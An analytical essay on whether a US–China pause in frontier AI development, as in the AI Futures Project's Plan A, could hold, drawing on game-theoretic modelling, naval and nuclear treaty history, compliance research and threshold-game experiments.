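Under the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two countries stop training new models after the 2029 deal until they trust the inspections, and resume in January 2030. They then raise a shared ceiling on capability together. Companies have to publish their algorithms, though not their trained models, and the AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. When AI reaches the level of top human experts, the countries pause again, from 2035 to 2040, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger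 ones safe.

To discourage cheating, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, so that each country can destroy its rival's. If the deal collapses, each side destroys the other's data centres, or the owner destroys its own to stop the rival from seizing them. The proposal's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

Plan A sets a deadline for its deal because the deal isn't expected to last for ever. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Arms treaties tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. Inspectors would also miss some chips. Plan A estimates that they could locate 98.5 per cent, and that a government secretly using the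 rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would keep lowering the amount of hardware a dangerous system needs.

Plan A's authors prefer it to an indefinite halt because they think even a well-run halt would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

### Who gains while the deal lasts

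Plan A would change the balance of power even if everyone complied. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that China is now well behind in both computing power and algorithms, and that the plan would nearly close both gaps. The United States' share of the world's AI compute would fall from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 per cent. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger doesn't settle disagreements over relative power, and that the terms most likely to attract China are also the most likely to put off Washington.

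Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of how much this should worry the United States. Suppose it expects 70 per cent of strategic control from a race today, which is worth 1.48. If it signs and the deal holds, it shares control equally and gets 2.5. If the deal collapses after China has caught up, it gets only 1.0 from a race between equals. So it should sign if it thinks the deal has at least a 32 per cent chance of holding.

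Davidson's main objection raises that figure. Plan A holds back software while data centre construction continues, and total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2040, an explosion that would once have taken a year could take a day.

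If a race after the collapse carried a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of Gan's 40, it would be worth only 0.4 to each country, and the United States would need to be 51 per cent sure that the deal would hold. A government that puts the risk of a race at 20 per cent, both now and later, would need to be 71 per cent sure. So the case for signing Plan A depends on believing that today's race is very dangerous, which fits Davidson's remark that the extra compute is a small drawback to anyone who is already very pessimistic.

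Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat to destroy data centres, which is supposed to prevent the agreement from collapsing. If the United States cheated, carrying out the threat would worsen China's position in the race that followed. Both countries would lose their data centres and be left with chips they had kept in storage, in the proportions they had before the deal, so China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots abroad, and lose its own, or the United States could quickly rebuild.

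As a fix, Davidson suggests that AI systems could carry out the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

### Why a frozen lead loses its value

Gan's test is about a slower kind of decay, which would happen even if nobody cheated and both countries left their models unchanged.

In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, but it slows as the follower gets closer because it closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

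Chips keep arriving during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out at month 12 starts with twice the research capacity it had when the pause began and reaches the frozen leader in 8.61 months. The extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not its learning from the leader, so catch-up time doesn't fall all the way to six months.

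The response window shrinks along with catch-up time, so inspectors must work harder to find a breakout in time. The table's last column shows each country's payoff from the pause after paying for the least monitoring that deters cheating. In a race, each country's payoff would be 1.0.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed a month | Payoff from the pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
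| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, but the two countries would pay for enough monitoring only until month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Deterring a breakout requires 0.383 expected findings within the catch-up time, and the countries will pay for at most 0.0556 findings a month (0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89). At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost so much that both countries would rather race.

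This is an unusual commitment problem. In Powell's theory, one side visibly grows stronger, whereas here the gap between the two countries' models never changes. Gan notes that the visible gap is therefore a poor measure of how much time is left.

### What moves the date

Gan repeats the calculation with other inputs. All the results below are for a 36-month pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
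| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 60 per cent of control from a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
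| Equal rivals, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the pause holds for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could catch up.

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable without making a breakout more attractive. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Cutting the 10 per cent risk in the game by the same proportion raises the pause's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries are then willing to pay for more monitoring and need less of it, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

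The window needs a different definition when rivals are equal, because whoever breaks out is immediately ahead. Gan supposes that the breakout becomes decisive when the secret programme has done as much research as a country at full speed could do in the first 12 months. Research capacity doubles over 12 months and grows by 49 per cent over 6.89 months. A secret programme can therefore do that much research in 6.89 months if it starts with about 2.04 times the original capacity (1 / 0.49). At one doubling a year, capacity reaches that level after 12.4 months.

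The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is. With the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's own scenario, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, because the threat to restart isn't credible before month 6.1. If full-speed development instead carries a 25 per cent risk, a race is so much less frightening that the deal fails at month 0.1.

### How the inputs compare with the evidence

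Gan's date is most sensitive to compute growth and the cost of monitoring. In Plan A's numbers, as Forethought quotes them, compute doubles about every five months from 2030 to 2033, slightly faster than Gan assumes. From 2034 to 2040, a period that includes the pause, it doubles about every 12 to 36 months.

Other countries would have largely caught up with the United States by 2035, so Gan's case of equal rivals fits better than the case of a leader and a follower. Putting different growth rates into Gan's formula for equal rivals, with a 12-month lead still decisive, gives these dates:

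| Compute doubles every | Basis | Last month in which the pause can hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | Gan's assumption | 12.4 |
| 9 months | An intermediate case | 17.1 |
| 12 months | Plan A, fastest growth from 2034 | 21.9 |
| 36 months | Plan A, slowest growth from 2034 | 60.2 |

At the slowest rate, Plan A's pause would barely last its full five years, so how long it could hold depends heavily on how strictly the two countries limit new chips. These dates don't account for new algorithms, which companies would keep inventing and publishing. Regulators would ban the most dangerous ones, but a government that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

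Gan's six-month gap between the rivals is also uncertain. It is the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's proposed range of four to eight months, and it rests on judgement rather than measurement.

In Gan's example, the catch-up time is twice the lag. If that ratio held for a three-month lag, China would catch up in about six months, and no pause could start at Gan's monitoring cost. But a follower that relies heavily on diffusion takes longer to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, says that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. China's shortage of chips would also lengthen the catch-up time. Gan calculates that if a follower learned nothing from the leader, a pause could start only if the lag was at least 11.6 months with equal compute, or 4.9 months if the follower had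 a quarter of the leader's compute. By the same formula, the minimum would be about three months if the follower had a tenth, as China does before the deal in Plan A.

Gan also keeps each government's values fixed for the whole pause. If governments came to value control twice as highly, which is plausible as AI becomes more useful, the pause in the main example would hold only until about month 11. Progress on safety could also shorten the pause. If research during the pause convinced both governments that a race carried a 30 per cent risk instead of 40, a race would be worth 1.3, they would need a window of 10.3 months, and the deal would fail before month 6.

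The game treats each review date separately, so it doesn't include what governments expect to happen at later ones. Repeated renewals could help, as Gan says, because a government with more future cooperation to lose has more reason to comply. But expecting the deal to end could also make it end sooner. Suppose both governments see some chance that the pause will collapse into a race after the 12 months a breakout takes. That lowers the value of keeping the pause but not the value of breaking out. By Gan's formulas, once that chance exceeds about 16 per cent, no level of monitoring would let the pause start.

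Two more of Gan's assumptions make it hard to apply the dates to Plan A. The simulated pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, whereas Plan A's begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts. In Gan's model, research at the top-expert level goes ten times as fast for the same compute. Gan also assumes that a follower wins a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes the frozen leader. Yet in the same model, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still be the first to reach top-expert AI, at month 39.6, so the follower would gain nothing by breaking out if the decisive advantage came from reaching that level first.

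Gan calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The value of control, the value of survival and the monitoring cost are all invented, and changing any of them can move the date by a year or more. A much safer conclusion is that a pause gets harder to keep as compute grows, so something else has to improve to offset this. The improvement need not be large. In Gan's main example, the pause would hold at month 24 if monitoring costs had fallen by about 17 per cent.

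### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers and stopped nearly all new battleship building for ten years. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit the number of cruisers. The navies soon began building cruisers up to both limits.

A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to cap cruisers, because Britain wanted many small ones and the United States wanted fewer large ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but exempted surface ships of up to 600 tons. Japan armed one class of these small ships so heavily that one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

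Each cap moved the competition to whatever the treaty had left out. A limit on training runs would probably do the same, since companies could put more effort into algorithms or into running existing models with more computing power.

Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the old limit allowed. Japan is a poor fit for the rising power in Fearon's theory, because the United States could build far more ships in an open race. Some Japanese admirals had defended the treaty for that reason, but they lost the argument to officers who found the lower ratio humiliating, at a time when the military was gaining influence over the government. Japan's values changed more than its relative strength did, and a model with fixed values would not have captured that change.

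The battleship limits still held for about 14 years, probably in part because battleships took several years to build. A navy that saw a rival start one had plenty of time to respond. Gan's response window for AI is a year at most.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology share its peaceful uses with the rest of the world. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries, trained their scientists, and published much previously secret information. Recipients promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes, and many accepted inspections.

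India got a research reactor from Canada and heavy water to run it from the United States. It also learned to extract plutonium from used fuel, partly from American publications and training. In 1974 it set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from that reactor, and maintained that the test was peaceful and broke no promise. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, but India already had the reactor and the knowledge.

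Most countries that received reactors never built a bomb, and the programme led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections have constrained many of those countries. The programme may have been worthwhile on balance. But the benefits it offered for joining also made leaving easier, and later penalties could not undo that.

Plan A has the same weakness in a stronger form, because published algorithms are a central part of the deal. The plan calls for progress to be reversible. Destroying data centres would reverse the growth in compute, but every country would still know how to rebuild what it had lost. Davidson notes that if the deal collapsed, China would be at the frontier of algorithms, and most likely of chip technology too.

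### Why a fixed limit on compute wears out

Many AI proposals limit how much computing can be used to train a model, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capability. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips this year, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year. After four years, the same run needs about 120 chips. A treaty that still set its limit at 10,000 chips would then allow runs with about 81 times the computing needed for the one it was meant to prevent.

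Lowering the limit each year would keep it meaningful but make inspection much harder, because satellites can't spot a data centre with 120 chips. Alexander expects that once a dangerous system can be trained on the kind of hardware a university owns, no agreement between distrustful governments will be possible, since anyone could be hiding a few machines.

Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, restricts dangerous research as well as the scale of training. The treaty might postpone superintelligence for decades, so a fixed compute limit alone would hardly be enough. But inspectors would struggle to find research done on a laptop or in conversation. Plan A instead makes all research public, which lets everyone see which algorithms are dangerous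 but also gives those algorithms to anyone with hidden chips.

### Reviews, indexed limits and expiry dates

The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider revisions, because its drafters knew that technology would change. An AI treaty would need far more frequent reviews. In Gan's example, inspectors who take ten months to detect a breakout are in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. Gan suggests shortening the time allowed for detection on a schedule. To match the follower's catch-up time, the limit would have to fall from 12 months to under 9 after one year and under 6 after two.

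The rule for what happens when a review ends in disagreement matters more than how often reviews take place. If the old limit stays in force, a country that benefits as it erodes can block a new one by refusing to agree. The members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing cuts by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, but two governments can't outvote each other. They could instead agree at the start that the limit will fall every year unless both want to stop it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no real decision procedures, which is a serious gap because the plan requires the two countries to keep agreeing on how fast to raise the ceiling.

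A limit could also follow an index of algorithmic progress. This would be more accurate than a fixed schedule if both sides trusted the index, but much of the evidence would come from the companies that the limit restricts. A company that found a more efficient method would have a reason to hide it, since reporting it would lower the limit. Outsiders also find the rate of progress hard to measure. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) names the current rate of software progress as the main source of doubt about how much a cut in compute would slow AI down. A fixed schedule would give nobody a reason to misreport, but if progress turned out slower than expected, the limit would become needlessly strict and both countries would be more tempted to leave.

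Clauses that let parties loosen an agreement's limits have a poor record. When Britain, France and the United States signed a new naval treaty in 1936 without Japan, they allowed themselves to exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did. In 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building, they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The clause protected them from Japan and kept the treaty formally in force, but it did little to slow the arms race.

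An expiry date can help because a breakout is less attractive if the pause will soon end anyway. In Gan's main example, catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. If the pause lasted less than about 26 months in total, no more than 6.89 months would remain by then, so a follower could narrow the gap but not overtake the leader before the restart. For equal rivals, the limit is about 19 months. Renewing the pause would not restart these limits, because the chips bought during it would still be there.

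Those chips would also make the restart more dangerous. In Gan's model, development that takes 18 months at full speed would take about six months after a 26-month pause. If the treaty expired with nothing to replace it, both countries would enter a faster race than the one they had left, so the treaty would need terms for what follows the pause, such as Plan A's shared ceiling.

The most direct remedy is to limit new chips as well as new models. If compute and algorithms both stood still, catch-up time would stay at 12 months, and the monitoring that was enough at the start would remain enough. Davidson leans towards starting this way, partly because governments can relax a cap on chips later, whereas reversing a decision to build data centres would mean destroying them. However, a cap would force developers to improve AI through new algorithms, which may produce systems whose reasoning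 is harder for people to read.

Larsen thinks a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute is worth working out and would be easier to enforce. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen thinks building more data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern, verification is reliable, and the threat to destroy the data centres is reliable. Nobody can yet show that the last two conditions hold.

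## What treaty records, experiments and simulations show

Every calculation so far is conditional. A pause can hold until month 18.9 if governments have Gan's payoffs and act on them. No government has ever paused AI development under inspection, so there is no outside evidence to check those payoffs against. But there is evidence on some of the assumptions about behaviour, such as whether enforcement changes what states do and whether people who share a danger stop before they reach it.

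### What happened after countries signed treaties

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first statistical review of what treaties achieve, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, team member Mathieu Poirier explains that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine. The team had announced in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare policy fields and enforcement mechanisms, so its main results are less likely to have come from trying many comparisons until something turned up.

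Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction, and some may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that child labour rose among countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and fell among those that joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that breaking them has few consequences.

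Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This weakens the case for AI proposals that consist mostly of reporting and inspection, and it fits the earlier result that detecting a breakout deters nobody unless a response follows.

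Trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement clause. One possible reason is that a country hurt by a new tariff can raise its own tariffs without asking anyone. A country hurt when another breaks an AI agreement could also respond on its own, but restarting a dangerous race is much more harmful than raising a tariff.

The review is less informative about a deal between two governments because it covered only treaties with more than two parties. That excludes the American and Soviet missile treaties, which are probably the closest precedents. The review also pooled results as Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its uncertainty. These indicate how confident we can be that a treaty changed something, but not how large the change was, and a treaty that worked can look ineffective if researchers had too little data.

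The finding on enforcement may not be causal either. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. They may also insist on penalties where cheating is most tempting, which would make enforcement look less effective than it is. *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* notes that the large statistical studies use controversial methods and that case studies tend to be more positive.

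Two other results are more encouraging for a deal between Washington and Beijing. Treaties negotiated among fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories. Effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller at ratification, and absent once the treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating may itself change how governments behave. If so, the AI dialogue that the United States and China began in 2026 could be useful without binding terms. But governments may also sign treaties when they are already changing course, in which case good behaviour soon after signing would be weak evidence that an agreement will last.

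### High compliance with easy promises

Another way to judge treaties is to count how often countries keep them. In the early 1990s several scholars concluded that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that countries mostly promise what they would have done anyway. Compliance can therefore be high with little enforcement if treaties demand little.

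Suppose governments sign 76 undemanding treaties and 4 demanding ones, and keep 95 per cent of the undemanding ones but only 40 per cent of the demanding ones. Overall compliance is 92 per cent, but that figure would greatly overstate the chance that governments would keep a fifth demanding treaty.

Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and if one cheats, high tariffs return for some time. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. The deepest cut that can be sustained is about 37 per cent, and it requires permanent punishment.

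The first two American and Soviet agreements to limit long-range nuclear weapons were shallow by this standard. The 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none and let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The 1979 agreement allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The later INF and START treaties made real cuts with little formal enforcement, which looks like evidence against Downs and colleagues. They answer that the Soviet Union was changing so much by then that its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty.

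The best positive evidence from treaty records comes from trade, where rules and enforcement grew stricter together. Under GATT, a country could block a ruling against itself. Under the World Trade Organization, which took over from GATT in 1995, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. Enforcement still depended on the consent of the strongest members. The United States has blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which since December 2019 has had too few judges to hear a case, so a country that loses can stall by appealing.

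By the same reasoning, perfect compliance with the US–China channel for AI incidents would be almost no evidence that the two governments would comply with a pause. Neither gains much by breaking a promise to keep the channel open, whereas under Gan's payoffs each would gain 0.7 by breaking out of a pause if the other did not respond.

### Violations without bad intent

Downs and colleagues were arguing mainly against Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two lawyers who thought that wilful violations were rare. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) attributes most violations to unclear treaty language, governments' inability to do what they promised, and the time needed to make the promised changes. It recommends helping governments comply, clarifying the rules and holding talks, with sanctions used sparingly because they are costly and hard to organise.

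A government may break a treaty because it lacks the capacity to comply. If it promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent, it has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them, because it doesn't run most of the power stations and cars. It may fall short despite trying. Ambiguous terms also cause problems. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed certain radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which may or may not have counted as the edge. When the United States didn't react, the Soviet Union built another about 700 kilometres inside the border, at Krasnoyarsk, which was a much clearer violation.

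Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure overall compliance. For example, there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption, which they find more useful than assuming that states constantly recalculate their interests. They also acknowledge that even perfect compliance can be useless. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

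Managerial explanations, which attribute treaty violations to unclear wording, too little time or limited capacity, fit the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s badly. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons instead of the permitted 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each about 20 per cent over their announced size. The navies that built these ships were also able to weigh them, so limited technical capacity does not explain the excess well. These explanations also account poorly for compliance with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution. Its wording was clear, its members had enough time, and those with greater political capacity complied no better.

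Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged from three to more than thirty times the limit. The rules then required separate tanks for ballast water, so ships no longer needed to carry it in their oil tanks. Compliance was almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. An inspector in port could see whether a ship had them, which supports the managerial emphasis on transparency. But a port could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues doubt that transparency alone would have worked.

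For AI, the tanker case favours rules about equipment features that inspectors can see, such as the speed of connections between chips, over rules about what happens inside a data centre. It also suggests giving somebody the power to refuse service to equipment that fails inspection.

The managerial view would probably explain accidental violations of an AI treaty better than it would explain a breakout. The United States and China have capable governments, but the treaty would bind companies that those governments only partly control, and the parties would honestly disagree about the meaning of phrases such as "frontier training run". Treating every such dispute as cheating would lead to more false accusations, which make real cheating harder to deter. But if a government ordered a secret training run, neither technical assistance nor clearer wording would remove its reason to cheat.

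Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. But a government can write penalties into a treaty, while it can't produce cheap substitutes or change people's minds on demand.

### Why famous cases mislead

The few treaties that writers on AI governance keep citing are a poor sample. Historians write at length about the Montreal Protocol because it worked and about the Biological Weapons Convention because it failed badly. Few people have heard of the agreements that made little difference, and nobody can study the ones that negotiators abandoned because they expected cheating.

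A success with inspectors and a failure without them are also not enough to establish that inspectors made the difference. We need to compare them with a success without inspectors and a failure with them. The limits on battleships held for about 14 years without inspectors, because battleships are hard to hide. Inspectors working in Iraq before 1991 missed its nuclear programme. Adding these two cases makes inspection look less decisive and the visibility of the banned activity look more important, but four cases are far too few to measure either effect.

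Well-known cases are more useful for refuting general claims than for supporting them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, which shows that secrecy doesn't always prevent a deal between rivals. But we can't estimate from one case how often rivals would agree to a deal.

### Stopping short of a danger point

Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which groups face which rules. Scott Barrett, whose theory predicts small treaty coalitions, and Astrid Dannenberg studied shared dangers in a 2012 experiment. Groups usually avoided a collective loss when they knew exactly how much they had to do to prevent it, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough.

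*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment that varied this uncertainty. Each of ten players received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip anyone bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of them binding, and then bought their chips in a single round.

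Ten groups played each version. The last column, calculated from the rules, shows how much one more chip is worth to the player who buys it when the group's total is within the possible range.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Value of one more chip to its buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 80% | €15.05, if it is the 150th |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% | About €1.50 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% | About €0.80 |
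| Between 135 and 165 | 0% | About €0.50 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% | About €0.20 |

The ten players can buy 100 cheap chips between them, and every chip after that costs €1. If the threshold is 150 and each player has bought 15 chips, a player who drops one saves €1 but loses €15, so nobody wants to, and the game is a stag hunt. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by only about 1 percentage point. That is worth about €2 to the ten players together but only about €0.20 to the buyer, who paid €1 for the chip, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

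Buying another chip pays for itself only when the range is narrower than about 16 chips, and groups succeeded only in the versions with a range that narrow. Most groups still failed when the range was 145 to 155, perhaps because a chip is worth buying only if the other members have already brought the total close to the range.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning partway through a game would help. They put 240 people from an Australian campus into groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, players could pay $0, $2 or $4 a round into a common fund, and if the fund ended below a threshold they lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these groups learned halfway through that the range was narrower.

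| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that reached $120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning seems to have helped, although with ten groups in each row the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance. After that warning, a group could have made itself completely safe by paying $132, or $22 a player, but only 20 per cent of groups did.

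The players also cooperated more than they would have from self-interest alone. For groups that never got a warning, the calculated equilibrium was a total of about $11, but they paid $101. A calculation like Gan's may therefore underestimate how much people cooperate, though in this case the extra cooperation was not enough to keep most groups safe.

### A danger point for AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes uncontrollable. Suppose a country gains 0.2 from each further step in capability and loses 3, the loss from catastrophe in Gan's example, if it crosses the danger point. If everyone knew which step was fatal, no country would take it. If any of the next 30 steps were equally likely to be fatal, the first would carry an expected loss of 0.1, less than the 0.2 gain, so it would be worth taking. Each safe step makes the next one riskier, but a country would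 rationally keep going until 15 steps remained. By then it would have run a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the 0.2 is an advantage over a rival that is advancing just as fast, both countries take the risk and neither gets ahead.

This gives governments a reason to pay for research that narrows the range of where the danger might lie, as well as research that makes AI safer. A finding that the danger lies "somewhere in the next several generations of models" would probably change little, while a finding that it lies in the next one might change a lot. The two governments could also agree on a limit well below the danger. Slightly exceeding that limit would probably not trigger the danger, so the limit would need enforcement that a precisely known danger threshold would not.

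Conditions in a campus laboratory differ greatly from those at a summit. The Australian players were 24 years old on average and earned about $20. Governments have far more at stake, expert advice, and months to think, which could make them more careful. They also have domestic rivals and may doubt that the danger exists, which the players knew it did. Two governments that deal with each other for decades can also punish each other, which the anonymous players couldn't do.

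The samples are also small. If eight of ten groups succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent. The difference in results between known and unknown thresholds is much better supported than any single percentage, because several experiments have found it and the incentives explain it.

### Writing a proposal out as a story

Treaty records and experiments are about agreements in general. Supporters of a particular proposal can test it by writing a detailed story in which it succeeds, a method that the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls scenario scrutiny. They start with the proposal and a view of how AI will develop, then ask at each point what happens next and whether each actor has already done everything that serves its interests. This produces a dated sequence of events that others can criticize.

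The AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing its story, it realised that much of the technology for checking such a pause didn't exist yet. It revised the earlier part of the story to include an emergency programme to develop this technology, and gave that work a higher priority in its recommendations. Gan's equations would not have exposed this gap because they assume that working monitoring is available at a given price.

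A story can also show that a sound policy doesn't address the main problem. In one of the project's examples, an American company has a powerful system that it doesn't trust, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause might have prevented some reckless releases earlier, but it does little to resolve the company's choice between continuing and losing its lead.

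The writer of a scenario chooses every event, and can easily have the rival sign at a convenient moment. Detail also makes a story feel more likely than it is. If a plan needs ten things to go right in turn, and each has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the plan has about a 35 per cent chance of working. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who rely on a single scenario are more likely to get stuck on their first estimate of a risk.

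Testing a proposal against several scenarios helps, especially if somebody else wrote them. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes five futures built from six major uncertainties. The scenarios leave out British government action so that officials can add a policy to each one and see where it fails. A supporter of an AI treaty who did this would at least have to explain how the treaty copes with futures they didn't choose.

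A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objects to the question about interests, arguing that Donald Trump's tariffs and export controls seem to follow ego or whim more than any national interest, so a story in which every actor pursues its interests could be badly wrong. The same objection applies to every payoff table. It is a good reason to test a proposal against an erratic leader, but not to assume that such a leader will keep the agreement.

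### Giving the roles to people

In a tabletop exercise, the designer writes the starting situation and a brief for each role, and different people play the governments and companies. A facilitator decides the results of their moves. The exercise produces a record of moves, offers and misunderstandings. Each player looks after one role's interests, whereas a lone writer has to remember to make the rival act selfishly. The AI Futures Project values its own exercise for this reason.

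Players also make moves that analysts leave out of the table. In Gan's model, countries can only pause or advance, but players in MIRI's exercises often chose sabotage. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements, which repeatedly came under strain. Weak cybersecurity and sudden crises often changed the course of a game. This is some evidence against treating an agreement as a single decision to sign, though it comes from the facilitators' own observations.

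*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* describes World Climate, a role-played negotiation in which six delegations set emissions and funding, and a computer model calculates the effect on the climate. AI has no comparable model that experts accept, so the facilitator has great power over the result. If a player orders a cyberattack on a data centre, the facilitator has to decide whether it delays the rival by a week or a year, and that decision can determine whether deterrence appears to work.

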